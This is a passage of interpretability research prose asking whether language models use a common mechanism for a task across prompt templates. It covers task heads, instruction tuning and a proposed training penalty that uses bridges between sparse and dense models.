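Sparsity only limits a model's connections, so there is no strong reason to expect it to produce human categories. Training a model to follow instructions seems more relevant, because it teaches the model to respond to descriptions of tasks as well as examples. But Davidson and colleagues found that instructions and examples shared the same number of top heads before and after this training, seven in the smaller Llama model and four in the larger one. They think the training adds another way of working out the task. Yang and colleagues found more lexical task heads after such training for most tasks, so it may strengthen a common representation without merging the other ways the model works out a task.

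Researchers could instead train for a common mechanism directly. Gao and colleagues do something similar between two models. They train a sparse model alongside a dense one, pass internal states back and forth through translating layers called bridges, and penalise the sparse model when the mixed computation changes the dense model's predictions. The same idea could work between templates in a single model. A researcher would insert an intermediate state from a BABA prompt into an ABBA prompt and train the model to produce the answer a common algorithm would give.

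Someone would have to decide which prompts and which intermediate states should match, so the human-defined task would become a training target. The model might learn a common mechanism only for the templates used in training, so the test would need new ones. Comparing the model with one trained in the same way but without the penalty would show how the penalty affects accuracy. If the model trained with the penalty did better on unfamiliar wordings, that would support the compression argument, but if it did worse, the separate algorithms were probably useful.
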